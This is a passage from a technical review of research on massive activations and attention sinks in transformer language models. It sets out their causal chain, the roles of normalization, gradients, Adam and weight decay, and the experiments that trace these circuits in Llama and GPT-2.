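| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

Every step-up block is a feed-forward block in the first quarter of the network. Cancellation varies more across models, taking one to four blocks and involving attention blocks in four of the seven models. For Llama 2 7B, the table lists a single step-down block, while An and colleagues describe a gradual decline over the last layers.

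### Which tokens set off the amplifier

A token's vector must already point toward s when it reaches the step-up block. Whether it does depends more on the token's position than on its meaning. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed every item of a model's vocabulary at the start of the text, and over 98% of the items developed massive activations in each of the seven models (31,887 of 32,000 in Llama 2 7B). The same items rarely did so at later positions. The exceptions at the start were mostly rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose embeddings had hardly changed since initialization.

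The causal mask accounts for the difference because it lets the first token attend only to itself. The attention block therefore multiplies that token's normalized vector by the same matrix for every text, and training can shape this matrix so that it turns almost any starting vector toward s. A later token receives a mixture of other tokens' values, which changes with the text and usually points elsewhere.

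This explanation fits a finding described in *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026), that the sink disappears in Llama and Mistral models when the input is one repeated token. Averaging identical values gives the same value, whatever the weights, so every copy leaves the attention block with the same vector as the first. If the first copy sets off the amplifier, all of them do, and none stands out. The paper also points out that models without a start-of-text marker have sinks at the first position too, so the marker's embedding can't be the general cause.

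Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that periods and line breaks reach s by a similar route. The embeddings of these tokens line up with the scale factors that the model applies after normalization, which makes their vectors unusually large at the input to early attention blocks. In many heads, these tokens then attend mostly to themselves, so they pass through nearly the same fixed matrix as a first token.

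This can't fully explain Llama 2 7B, where only the first period or line break spikes although later ones have the same embedding. An and colleagues found that in "Summer is warm! Winter is cold. Spring is good." the sinks are "Summer" and the first period. When they changed that period to an exclamation mark, the second sink moved to the final period, which was now the first in the text.

### How normalization fixes the sink's key and value

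Normalization shrinks a massive activation before it reaches the attention block. Because massive activations make up nearly all of the length of a sink token's vector, normalization also pushes the ordinary channels toward zero and makes the vectors of different sink tokens nearly the same, as Sun, Chen and colleagues noted in 2024.

Their measurements from Llama 2 7B show how strong the effect is. The table treats the two pairs of massive activations as two sink tokens, gives the two channels the signs they have on average, and sets every other channel to the median size of 0.2. It leaves out the learned scale factors.

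| Token | Larger spike channel | Smaller spike channel | Size of every other channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink A, before normalization | 2,622 | −1,547 | 0.2 |
| Sink A, after | 55.1 | −32.5 | 0.004 |
| Sink B, before normalization | 802 | −477 | 0.2 |
| Sink B, after | 55.0 | −32.7 | 0.014 |

An ordinary token with 0.2 in every channel would have 1 in every channel after normalization. In the two sinks, two channels are large after normalization and the other 4,094 are almost zero, so whatever the channels at 0.2 encoded about the word is nearly lost. No channel can exceed √4,096 = 64, however large the massive activation is. Sink A's vector is more than three times as long as sink B's before normalization, but afterwards the cosine between the two is about 0.9999.

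Real vectors are somewhat less sparse. The fifth-largest activation in the same hidden state was 157, which would still be about 3 after normalization in sink A, or 11 in sink B. Even so, Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured cosine similarities close to 1 among the spike tokens' vectors after the step-up block, although these vectors had differed before it.

A head computes the sink's key by multiplying this vector by its key matrix. With only two channels that matter, the result is approximately

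k ≈ 55 r₁ − 33 r₂

where r₁ and r₂ are the rows of the key matrix that belong to the two spike channels. The key is therefore nearly the same for every sink token in every text. The same holds for the value, with two rows of the value matrix in place of r₁ and r₂. This is why the model can treat the sink as a constant that it stores in its weights.

Normalization makes the sink's value constant but not small. A random value matrix would give sinks and ordinary tokens values of about the same size. For the sink's value to be small, the two rows of the value matrix that combine to form it must be short or nearly cancel in that combination. The forward chain explains why such rows would give every sink token a small value, but not why training produced them. An and colleagues observed the small values in most heads and layers but didn't explain them.

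The massive activation makes the small value easy to learn. Adding a small amount to row r₁ of the value matrix changes the sink's value by 55 times that amount, but an ordinary token's value by only about that amount. Each head can therefore adjust the sink's key and value with very little effect on the other tokens.

### Why only some heads sink

Every head in a layer receives the same normalized vector for the sink, but only some heads put nearly all their attention on it, because each head's key and query matrices arrange the vectors differently. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in sink heads, the queries of ordinary tokens were closer to the sink's fixed key than to the other keys. In heads without a sink, the queries were about equally far from both kinds of key, and attention depended on the content of the text.

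Suppose a head's queries and ordinary keys have length 15 and the sink's key has length 10. With 128 dimensions per head, the score is the dot product divided by √128, or about 11.3. If the queries have a cosine of 0.6 with the sink's key and −0.1 with the ordinary keys, the scores are 7.95 and −1.99. With 1,000 other tokens, that gap of 9.9 gives the sink about 95% of the attention. In a head whose queries are at right angles to the sink's key, the sink's score is 0, the gap shrinks to about 2, and the sink's share falls to 0.7%.

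The measured scores in Llama 2 7B have the same pattern. Sun, Chen and colleagues averaged them over all heads in a layer and found that many scores between ordinary tokens were negative, while the scores on tokens with massive activations were slightly positive.

The sink's key is constant and only the queries vary, so a sink needs the queries of ordinary tokens to have something in common. Sun, Canziani and colleagues illustrate this with two-dimensional maps of one sink head and one other head, but this is weak evidence because such maps distort distances. An and colleagues found a more specific clue in the third layer of Llama 2 7B, where the queries and keys of the outlier tokens line up in dimensions 58 and 122 of the head. That is only half of what a sink requires, because a sink token's own query determines only where that token attends. Whether later tokens attend to it depends on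 their queries.

Position encoding probably explains why dimensions 58 and 122 are the two involved. Llama models encode position by rotating pairs of query and key dimensions, each pair at its own speed, and the usual implementation pairs dimension i with dimension i + 64. Dimensions 58 and 122 are therefore one of the slowest pairs. They rotate by only about 15 degrees over 1,000 tokens, so a query that matches the sink's key in these dimensions still matches it from far away.

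### Do the activations come before the attention?

If the chain is right, massive activations should never appear later in the network than the sinks they cause. In Llama 2 7B, *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) finds that the length of the first token's vector and the attention that token receives both jump at about layer 2. The paper measures each vector's length as it enters a layer, so even if both jumps occur at the same layer, the vector was already long before that layer computed attention. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that sinks appear in the layers after massive activations begin, and calls the sinks a downstream consequence.

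In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) compared the layers where massive activations and the attention sink emerged in three models. The massive activations emerged two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia-410m, and in the same layer in Llama 3 8B.

Coming first doesn't make something a cause, so Li also held the three channels with massive activations at zero or at their median in every layer of Llama 3 8B. The average attention on the first token fell from 0.675 to 0.049. Attention from each token to itself or to the previous token hardly changed, and holding three random channels fixed had no visible effect. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* reports a matching result for the start of the chain in the same model. Removing the first layer's feed-forward output at the start-of-text marker alone prevented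 both the massive activation and any sinks from forming.

In GPT-2 and Pythia-410m, however, Li's intervention left the sinks in place. Attention on the first token rose from 0.547 to 0.550 in GPT-2 and from 0.640 to 0.713 in Pythia. The intervention badly damaged the predictions of all three models, so general damage can't explain why the sink collapsed only in Llama. Li suggests that models with Llama's type of normalization and position encoding send the signal for the sink through a few channels, while older designs produce it elsewhere. The tests used eight texts and only the three largest channels, so a weaker signal spread over more channels might have survived in the older models. So far, the last step of the chain has strong support in Llama 3 8B but fails in the other two models.

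Attention can also help cause a massive activation. *Mind the Spike* (2026) studies models that take both images and text, where a piece of the image can develop a massive activation after a text token has developed one. Blocking the image piece's attention to that text token suppressed the image piece's massive activation on 75% to 100% of images. Attention to one sink can thus contribute to the next sink in the same pass, but the process is still one-way because the later token can't change the earlier one.

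### What would close the loop

In their survey, Su and colleagues call this chain "outlier circuits" and describe it as a "closed-loop mechanism" that sustains attention sinks. In the steps they list, large gate and up weights produce outlier neurons, the down projection and the residual stream turn these into massive activations, and the massive activations produce high attention scores with small values. But none of these steps leads from attention back to the weights or activations at the start.

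The causal evidence that Su and colleagues present also goes from outliers to attention. For example, they cite an experiment that removed three of the 6,144 experts (separate feed-forward networks) in a Qwen3 model. These three produced the extreme activations, and removing them made the sinks collapse. Su and colleagues also list the training dynamics of outlier circuits as largely unexplored, including when the circuits form and which training settings influence them. Any closed loop would have to be part of those dynamics.

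The survey also describes the mutual reinforcement of attention and value states, but adding it to the chain would not make the chain a loop. That feedback changes the query, key and value matrices of the attention-sink heads, whereas the massive activation comes from feed-forward weights in an earlier layer. For the whole circuit to form a loop, a stronger sink would have to make training enlarge those earlier weights or turn the first token's vector further toward s, and the larger activation would then have to strengthen the sink.

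An and colleagues propose a return path of this kind. Like Bondarenko and colleagues, they argue that earlier feed-forward blocks must produce larger activations because softmax requires wide gaps between scores. They add that these activations amplify the gradients that build up outlier weights, "reinforcing the cycle of extreme values". They retrained small models with altered attention to test softmax's role, but they did not trace the gradients back to the outlier weights. They also suggest that attention outliers produce extreme attention outputs, which the next feed-forward block amplifies. This conflicts with their own measurements, because the sink's value is small and a head that attends mostly to the sink therefore has a small output.

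*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* describes another route that a gradient could take. The attention sink forms first, the gradients that accumulate at it put pressure on earlier layers, and a massive activation grows in response. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that weakening the gradients that flow through the values suppressed massive activations while the sinks persisted. This result supports an influence of attention on activations during training. It also weakens the case for the reverse influence that a loop would need, because the sinks evidently formed without massive activations to sustain them.

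Normalization limits the loop even if both halves exist. With ordinary channels at 0.2 and the two spike channels in their usual ratio, normalization turns a value of 10 in the larger spike channel into 37, 100 into 54.8, and 2,622 into 55.1. Growth beyond 100 therefore barely changes the attention block's input, a general point that Sun, Canziani and colleagues also make. A stronger sink could reinforce the early growth of a massive activation, but the rise from 100 to 2,622 must have some other cause.

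## The case that gradients and the optimizer set the size of the activations

In the forward pass, normalization removes most of a massive activation's size from the next block's input, but in training the size has its full effect on the gradient that passes backward through the normalization step. When the larger spike channel of Llama 2 7B grows from 100 to 2,622, that gradient becomes about 26 times smaller. In a third account of the extremes, which builds on this effect, an attention sink gathers large gradients, the optimizer turns them into growing activations, and weight decay, a routine shrinking of the weights during training, limits the growth.

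### Gradients gather at the sink

*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* measures how strongly gradients from later tokens add up at the sink. It takes gradients at the normalized input to the attention block, where a token's query, key and value gradients combine, and divides the first token's gradient norm by the mean over the next 31 tokens. The paper calls a token with a high ratio a gradient sink. Median ratios were mostly between 10 and 100, both in small models trained for the paper and in four finished models, including Llama 3.1 8B. The finished models' gradients were computed on a test batch after training, so they are only indirect evidence of the gradients during training.

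A theorem in the paper links these gradients to attention. Suppose the error signals from later tokens share a mean μ, with random noise around it. If M is the total attention that the sink receives from all positions, then the expected squared norm of its value gradient is at least M²‖μ‖². The theorem does not specify the size of μ, so this bound is weak if the signals mostly cancel. The key gradient has an upper bound that also grows with M. The first token's query contributes nothing, because that token can attend only to itself.

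### A longer vector damps the gradient

The root-mean-square size of a token's vector x is its length divided by the square root of the number of channels, rms(x) = ‖x‖ / √d. Normalization divides x by this size and then multiplies each channel by a learned scale factor. If g is the gradient at the output of this step, the gradient gₓ that the step passes back to x obeys

‖gₓ‖ ≤ (γ / rms(x)) · ‖g‖

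where γ is the largest scale factor. All tokens share the scale factors, so a model can damp the gradient of one token alone only by lengthening that token's vector.

In the Llama 2 7B example, an ordinary token with 0.2 in every channel has an rms of 0.2, and the two spike channels give the sink an rms of about 48. The bound is therefore lower for the sink by a factor of 238. A gradient 100 times the ordinary size at the sink would come out of the normalization at less than half the ordinary size.

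The residual stream carries part of the gradient around the attention block and its normalization, and the value matrix receives its gradient before the backward pass reaches the normalization. A massive activation therefore shrinks only the gradient that reaches weights in earlier layers through the block.

In the models trained for the paper, the attention block amplified gradients most at first tokens with massive activations. Normalization then shrank these gradients most, and the total gradient in the residual stream usually changed little across the block. The shrinking follows from the normalization formula, so it is less informative than the finding that strong amplification and massive activations occur at the same places. Feed-forward blocks amplified the first token's gradient much less, which suggests that attention is the main source of the gradient pressure.

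### A floor without a ceiling

*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* interprets massive activations as regulators of the gradient. For any chosen limit τ, the condition

rms(x) ≥ γ‖g‖ / τ

is enough to keep ‖gₓ‖ at or below τ. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* objects that this condition sets a floor and no ceiling. A larger activation always satisfies it too, so it cannot predict where growth stops or why an activation later declines. Strictly speaking, it is not even a floor, because the gradient may also stay below τ when the activation is smaller.

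In Llama 2 7B, the larger spike channel would have to reach between 110 and 1,100 to bring a gradient of 10 to 100 times the ordinary size back to normal, but it reached 2,622.

The bound also doesn't explain why the activations grow. Training lowers the loss, and a smaller gradient doesn't necessarily mean a lower loss, so the damping could be a side effect of large activations rather than the reason for them. The exact derivative of the normalization suggests a possible cause, because it removes almost all of the gradient along x and leaves a gradient nearly perpendicular to x. A perpendicular step always lengthens a vector. For example, a step of length 3 takes a vector of length 10 to about 10.4. Strong gradients would therefore lengthen x quickly, and the growth would slow as the damping increased. This is only a rough inference, since training changes the weights and not x itself.

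The paper's causal evidence comes from V-scale, which weakened value gradients and suppressed massive activations but not sinks. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* reports that a learned gate on the attention output also reduces the first token's value gradient and that token's dominance in the residual stream. This result is harder to interpret because the gate also weakens the attention sink.

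### Adam keeps small gradients effective

The choice of optimizer matters as much as the gradients. When Guo and colleagues trained three-layer models on the Bigram-Backcopy task with Adam, the length of the start token's residual vector grew linearly during training. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the massive activation disappeared but the attention sink remained. Later tokens still send gradients back to the start token under SGD, so a gradient sink alone does not produce a massive activation.

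Guo and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They write the start token's vector as mη + ε, where η is a fixed direction that matches the sink's key, ε is everything else, and both have length one. Normalization keeps only the direction of the sum. A larger m turns the vector toward η, which raises the attention score, but once the vector points almost exactly along η, further growth hardly turns it. With the sink's value held at zero, they prove that m grows no faster than a constant times

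log t / (√t · m³)

A doubling of m thus cuts this limit to an eighth.

Under SGD, such a gradient soon has almost no effect. With the simulation's learning rate of 0.3 and a start at m = 1, the formula gives an m of only about 6.5 after 10,000 steps, and doubling that would take about 100 times as many steps. Adam instead divides the running average of the gradient by the square root of the running average of its square. If the gradient is one millionth at every step, both the average and the square root are one millionth, so the update is as large as for a gradient of one. The size of the update depends on whether the gradient keeps pointing the same way. In the simulation with Adam, m grew linearly after a warm-up phase.

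Adam may also explain why the size ends up in a few channels. It rescales the update to each weight separately, so it treats the channel directions differently from other directions in the residual stream, whereas SGD treats all directions alike. *S2D* (2026), a paper on making models easier to compress, reviews earlier experiments that support this. Models trained with Adam developed extreme channels, and models trained with SGD had far milder ones. When researchers rotated the coordinates in which Adam worked, the extremes disappeared without loss of performance. These experiments concern outlier channels in general, which need not be the massive activations of a sink token.

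### Growth against weight decay

Constant updates would make an activation grow forever. AdamW, the version of Adam that most language models use, opposes this growth by shrinking the weights by a small fraction at every step. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* studies the balance between the two in a model with 51 million parameters, trained for 40,000 steps, and in public checkpoints of the Pythia models. Let w be the weights that write to one channel of the residual stream. AdamW changes them by

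w ← w − η(u + λw)

where η is now the learning rate, u is the gradient after Adam's rescaling, and λ sets the strength of the weight decay. The weights grow when

G = −(w · u) / ‖w‖² > λ

so G measures how strongly the gradient maintains the channel.

In Pythia-410m, the weight decay λ is 0.01. With the raw gradient in place of u, G was only about 0.0001 for the large channels, so weight decay would have shrunk them about 100 times faster than the gradient could rebuild them. After rescaling, G was above 0.01 for the large channels as a group and close to zero for randomly chosen ones. Adam amplifies gradients that are small but persistent, as the raw gradients are here. The values of G are approximate because the researchers did not have the optimizer's own record and estimated the rescaling from 200 batches of Wikipedia text.

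To test whether weight decay limits the activations, they resumed training the small model from a checkpoint near the peak. Without weight decay, the median activation at the sink kept rising. With weight decay, it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate declined as usual. The massive activation was noisier, and at a constant learning rate it leveled off without falling.

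They also varied the decay strength λ between 0.05 and 0.4. With stronger decay, the massive activation peaked earlier and at a lower value. The peak value was roughly proportional to λ^(−1/2), so quadrupling the decay roughly halved it. Without decay, the activation did not peak within the run.

A short equation reproduces this exponent. Suppose that the activation is proportional to ‖w‖ and that the push from Adam weakens in proportion to 1/‖w‖. Then

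d‖w‖/dt = η (c / ‖w‖ − λ‖w‖)

with c a constant, and growth stops at ‖w‖ = √(c/λ). The exponent is not a prediction, because the researchers inferred the 1/‖w‖ from the same experiments. But the equation also implies that ‖w‖ grows as √t while decay is still weak, and they measured such growth. If Adam's push were constant, as in the simulation by Guo and colleagues, growth would stop at c/λ, and four times the decay would cut the peak to a quarter. Adam therefore seems to make up for only part of the weakening gradient.

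In the equation, the weights level off but never decline, so something else must cause the activation to fall after its peak. In the main run, ‖w‖ rose from 10.8 to 11.5 while the activation fell, because the activation per unit of weight dropped from 4.2 to 3.2. The paper does not establish why this ratio dropped. These numbers also imply that the activation was only about 45 near its peak, below the usual threshold of 100. The causal evidence on weight decay therefore comes from a small model with mild outliers, and it is strongest for the median activation.

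### What else holds the size in place

Something besides weight decay also limits the size of the activations. When the researchers doubled the weights of the largest channel during the decline, training removed 73% of the excess in the token's rms within 300 steps. Such pullback also occurred without weight decay. They then enlarged 16 channels together to reach the same rms, which distorted the vector's direction far less, and training removed 71% of the excess. The pullback therefore seems to depend on the token's overall size rather than on one special channel, but its cause is unknown.

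Gradient damping also seems to depend on the token's overall size. The researchers removed the large channels one at a time and multiplied the gradient norm at the sink by the token's rms, a product that the bound suggests should stay about constant. It was 0.94 without the massive activation and between 0.89 and 0.95 without each of the other large channels. However, removing the massive activation changed the rms by only about 5%. If the gradient did not depend on the rms at all, the product would have changed by about 5% too, which is within the observed spread. The test shows that the largest channel has no special role, but it provides little evidence on whether the gradient falls as 1/rms.

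Training also restores massive activations that researchers remove. In the 51-million-parameter model, training rebuilt the largest channel after researchers set its weights to zero. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) split the residual stream into two streams and protected one of them, to test whether the model would stop creating outliers. At both 160 and 290 million parameters, the stream the model uses for its predictions developed the usual start-token outlier in a fixed channel.

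In *Which the Eye Fears*, Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026) propose that massive activations persist for so long because later blocks hardly read the affected channels, although they still write to them. A block that ignores a channel gets little signal that the channel's value is too large. In four models, the value, query and feed-forward input matrices gave these channels less weight than others. The paper calls this "blindness", which is too strong for the value matrix, because even in the layer that ignored such a channel most, the matrix's weights for that channel typically had between half and two thirds of the usual length. When Mukhopadhyay and colleagues forced the value matrix to read all channels equally, the massive activations became smaller but did not disappear.

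### Which channels become massive

Nothing in the architecture determines which channels become massive. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* compares runs that differ only in their random seed:

| Model | Seed | Three largest channels at the sink |
|---|---|---|
| 51M | 1337 | 207, 399, 308 |
| 51M | 2024 | 263, 114, 399 |
| Pythia-410m | default | 357, 130, 966 |
| Pythia-410m | 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
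| Pythia-410m | 2 | 424, 584, 216 |

The Pythia runs have no large channels in common. The two small models share channel 399. If each model's three large channels were randomly distributed among the 512, a match would occur less than 2% of the time, but a single match is only weak evidence that training favors particular channels. The number of large channels, the layer where they arise and the position of the sink token also varied between seeds. The fixed positions of large channels in a given model, such as 1415 and 2533 in Llama 2 7B, are therefore probably due to chance in that training run.

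Which channels become outliers is settled early in training. In the default Pythia-410m run, the three channels that were largest at the end of training, at step 143,000, had held the top three ranks since about step 4,000. In the small model, the largest channel changed from 221 to 308 and then to 207, which remained the largest from about step 5,000. The outliers became more extreme long after that. In Pythia-410m, the top three channels' share of the sink's squared length rose from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at step 143,000, mostly because other channels shrank.

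It is still unclear why some large channels survive and others collapse, since both groups had similar values of G after rescaling. The surviving channels can partly compensate for one another. At step 16,000, removing any one of the three lowered the average attention on the first token by at most 0.015, while removing all three lowered it by 0.08. Li's similar intervention on the finished model raised that attention, so the sink may depend less on these channels by the end of training.

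### Two feedbacks that work in opposite directions

Extreme attention scores and extreme value states strengthen each other in a positive feedback loop. Gradients and activation size are linked by negative feedback instead, because attention brings large gradients to the sink, these gradients lengthen its vector, and the longer vector reduces the gradients. Normalization removes most of this growth before the vector reaches the attention block, so attention can increase the activation's size without being much affected by it.

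The two feedbacks change different weights, so both can operate in the same model, and Guo and colleagues combine them. In their explanation, the feedback between attention and values in upper layers keeps producing a gradient toward a higher score on the sink, and Adam's response to this gradient makes the residual vector grow.

The accounts differ in what they predict when training changes:

| Change to training | Attention and value states | Gradients and activation size |
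|---|---|---|
| SGD in place of Adam | Sink and small value still form | Sink forms, but the activation stays small |
| Stronger weight decay | No specific prediction | Massive activation peaks earlier and lower |
| Weaker value gradients | Value shrinks more slowly, and so attention grows more slowly | Massive activation is smaller, and the sink is unaffected |

The results with SGD and weight decay support the gradient account of massive activations. They are not evidence against feedback between attention and values, because that account does not cover activation size. Weakening the value gradients is a better test, because the two accounts then imply different behavior for the sink itself. But if the sink still grew at its normal speed, that would only rule out feedback in which attention depends on how small the value is, and the Bigram-Backcopy theorem does not require that dependence.

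## How outlier circuits are located and tested

Researchers usually study outlier circuits in a trained model. They search for extreme values, trace them back to the weights that produce them, and then change or remove part of the model to see whether the attention sink disappears.

### Thresholds for extreme values

A search for outliers needs a threshold for extreme values. An and colleagues look for values 1,000 times the mean, while Sun, Chen and colleagues require a magnitude above 100 and about 1,000 times the median. The two thresholds differ because an outlier raises the mean it is compared with. For example, if the larger sink token of Llama 2 7B has values of 2,622 and 1,547 in two channels and 0.2 in the other 4,094, its largest value is 13,110 times the median but only about 2,150 times the mean.

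The ratio of a vector's largest value to its mean also cannot exceed its number of channels, d, because the mean is at least the largest value divided by d. The 51-million-parameter model in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* appears to have 512 channels, so none of its tokens could reach a threshold of 1,000 times their own mean. An and colleagues average over all tokens in the input, which raises this limit for activations.

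Small models also tend to have smaller extreme activations. The activation in that 51-million-parameter model was only about 45 near its peak. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* reports four training runs of a 152-million-parameter Llama-style model. The first token's largest channel was on average 83 times the token's mean, far below 1,000, yet the model had a clear attention sink from the fifth layer on.

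Some larger models also fail the rule from Sun, Chen and colleagues. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 5,000 texts through 24 recent open models and applied the rule to each token's vector. The table shows the four models that failed and one of the twenty that passed, with the largest listed activation and the median of the same token's vector for each.

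| Model | Largest activation | Median | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7,968 | 13.9 | 573 | Fails |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 122 | 2.20 | 55 | Fails |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.42 | 280 | Fails |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 132 | 0.719 | 184 | Fails |
| gemma-2-2b | 2,992 | 50.5 | 59 | Passes |

Qwen2.5-1.5B fails the rule despite its huge peak because the rest of the token's vector is also large. The three Qwen3.5 models have modest activations overall. The values listed for gemma-2-2b would fail the rule, so if its pass is correct, a coordinate elsewhere in the model must have qualified.

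A model can fail the rule and still have an outlier circuit. Mao and colleagues used a looser rule, which requires a feed-forward output to exceed 100 and to exceed the median by a factor of only ten. With this rule, they found the same kind of circuit in Qwen2.5-1.5B as in five other models.

Ratios are even harder to interpret over time. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) follows each layer during training by the ratio of its largest activation to its median. This number moves when either part moves. Chen and colleagues' figures for four checkpoints of Ling-mini, a model whose developers released intermediate versions, show how much this matters:

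| Training tokens | Largest activation | Median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion | 7,648 | 3.59 | 2,130 |
| 10 trillion | 9,024 | 3.39 | 2,662 |
| 15 trillion | 9,600 | 4.06 | 2,365 |
| 20 trillion | 10,240 | 1.32 | 7,758 |

Between 10 and 15 trillion tokens, the largest activation rose but its ratio to the median fell. Between 15 and 20 trillion, the ratio more than tripled although the largest activation grew by only 7%. The figures may come from different layers at different checkpoints, which would further complicate the comparison. The ratio can also rise while the maximum falls. If the maximum drops from 2,000 to 1,500 and the median from 0.5 to 0.25, the ratio rises from 4,000 to 6,000, and a plot of the ratio alone would make the massive activation appear to grow.

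### Tracing the sink in GPT-2

After finding an extreme value, researchers work backward to its source. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) does this for the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Unlike Llama, GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position (the position embedding) to the token's own embedding, and each of its heads adds a learned constant vector (the query bias) to every query.

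If b is the query bias and kⱼ is the key of token j, every score on token j contains the term

b · kⱼ

This term does not depend on which token is attending, so a token with a large b · kⱼ attracts attention from all later tokens regardless of their content, as a sink must. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that, across the heads of layers 4 to 11, the term was far larger for the first position than for any other.

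They then asked whether the first token's word or its position made the term so large. They passed the position embedding alone through the first feed-forward block and added the result to the embedding. At the first position, this sum had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the position's actual contribution to the block's output. The similarity fell to 0.76 when they included the first layer's attention and normalization. This processed position signal has massive activations in a few channels, and the key matrices of later layers connect those channels strongly to the query bias.

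Researchers tested the circuit by changing one part at a time on 300 texts of 40 tokens each, drawn from film reviews, math problems and code. They measured the attention from tokens in the second half of each text to the first position, averaged over heads and layers 4 to 11.

| Change | Attention on the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 |
| Give position 1 the embedding of position 2 | 0.017 |
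| Swap the processed signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Swap their raw embeddings at the same point | 0.557 |
| Set the first token's word embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 0.283 |
| Remove all position embeddings | 0.099 |
| Set the key weights for three massive channels to zero | 0.367 |
| Set the key weights for three random channels to zero | 0.563 |

If every token spread its attention evenly, the score would be about 0.034. Swapping the processed signals therefore removes the sink from the first position completely, while deleting the word has no effect. The query bias explains only part of the sink, because more than 40% of the attention remains without the bias.

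The random-channel control shows that removing a small contribution to the attention score does no harm, but not that the massive channels matter for any reason besides their size. A key weight contributes to the score in proportion to the activation it multiplies. Three random channels most likely have ordinary activations at the first token, so setting their weights to zero removes very little. Swapping the raw embeddings has the same limitation, because they lack the large values that the feed-forward block adds.

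The drop to 0.367 also seems to conflict with Li's result that the sink in GPT-2 survives when the three channels with massive activations are held fixed. Normalization may explain the difference. Li changed the activations, so normalization would have enlarged the remaining channels, which may also carry some of the position signal. Ran-Milo and colleagues changed only the key weights, which leaves the normalized vector unchanged.

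This circuit cannot explain sinks in general. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that other models develop sinks without a query bias, without position embeddings or even without feed-forward blocks. They suggest that training forms sinks using whatever components the architecture has. A fix aimed at one circuit may therefore fail on another model, and training may form a new circuit if an architectural change removes the old one.

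### How Llama recognizes position zero

Llama has no learned position embeddings, so its first token must stand out in some other way. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* traces the attention sink to the first two layers. The researchers first removed the start-of-text marker to see whether its embedding was responsible. They measured the sink ratio, here the percentage of heads that give the first position more than 0.3 of their attention, both across all layers and with the first two excluded.

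| Model | Start marker | All layers | Without the first two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Present | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Removed | 89.4 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Present | 90.3 | 91.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Removed | 79.5 | 90.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Present | 87.5 | 87.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Removed | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Without the marker, the Llama models lose part of the sink in the first two layers and recover it almost completely in later layers. Mistral loses it in every layer, so its sink does depend on the marker. The paper attributes the difference to sliding-window attention, which limits each token's attention to a certain number of preceding tokens and so often excludes the start of the text.

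In the first layer, the causal mask gives the first token an attention output that no other token's value dilutes. A simple model in the paper estimates the effect on its length. Suppose that all value vectors have length one and the same cosine c with a shared direction, and are otherwise random. If pᵢ is the attention weight on token i, the expected squared length of the output is

c² + (1 − c²) Σᵢ pᵢ²

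For the first token, the sum and the length are both one. If c is 0.6 and a token spreads its attention evenly over 10 tokens, the length is about 0.65. The measured lengths in Llama 3.1 8B decline similarly, from 0.87 at the first token to 0.66 at the ninth and 0.59 at the 65th.

The feed-forward blocks turn this small difference into a large one. In Llama 3.1 8B, once the researchers subtract one attention head's output, the first token's vectors form a separate cluster after the first layer's up projection. The second layer's feed-forward block then lengthens these vectors and turns them toward a fixed direction. After two layers, the first token's vectors from different texts each have a cosine similarity close to one with their average.

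Most of this evidence is observational, and length alone is a weak signal because the second token's attention output has length 0.82, only 6% less than the first token's. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* tests the idea more directly by intervening on attention. In Llama 2 7B, blocking the token at index 10 from attending to any earlier token, while leaving later tokens' attention unchanged, turned it into a new sink. The same intervention created a sink in Llama 3 8B.

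They also produced a sink without changing the mask. If o is a token's attention output and μ is the average over many tokens, they replaced o with

o′ = μ + λ(o − μ)

Multiplying the token's deviation from the average output, μ, by a large λ made the token a sink, but multiplying its whole output by λ did not. The two resulting outputs differ only in the μ term, which the second change also enlarges. A token therefore has to differ strongly from the average output, and a longer vector alone is not enough. The paper describes the first change as amplifying variance, but a single token's output has no variance across texts, so "deviation from the average" is more accurate.

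### Changing one input channel

Mao and colleagues looked one step earlier, at the input to the feed-forward block that creates the massive activation. They gave Llama 3.2 1B short sequences of random tokens and compared the first token's input with the second's. Channel 894 differed most. In one example, its value was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.1 at the others, and no other channel of the first token exceeded 2 in magnitude.

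One test of channel 894 used random inputs drawn from a distribution with occasional very large values. The block produced massive activations when the largest value was moved into channel 894, but not when the same value was moved into channel 0 or channel 1742. This control is much better than the random channels in the GPT-2 study, because the value stays the same size and only its location changes.

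The weights explain the effect. For a very large value x in channel i, Mao and colleagues prove that the block's output approaches

x² Σⱼ αⱼωⱼ

where ωⱼ is the down-projection column of neuron j, scaled to length one. The coefficient αⱼ is the product of the neuron's gate and up weights for channel i and the original length of that column. If x is positive and the gate weight is not, αⱼ is zero. For channel 894, a single neuron, number 1417, accounts for 99.98% of the sum of the squared coefficients, and its down-projection column has the shape of the massive activation. This derivation does not need SiLU to leave the first token's inputs nearly unchanged, as the quadratic amplifier does. Mao and colleagues found that this condition roughly held in only one of their six models, Llama 2 7B.

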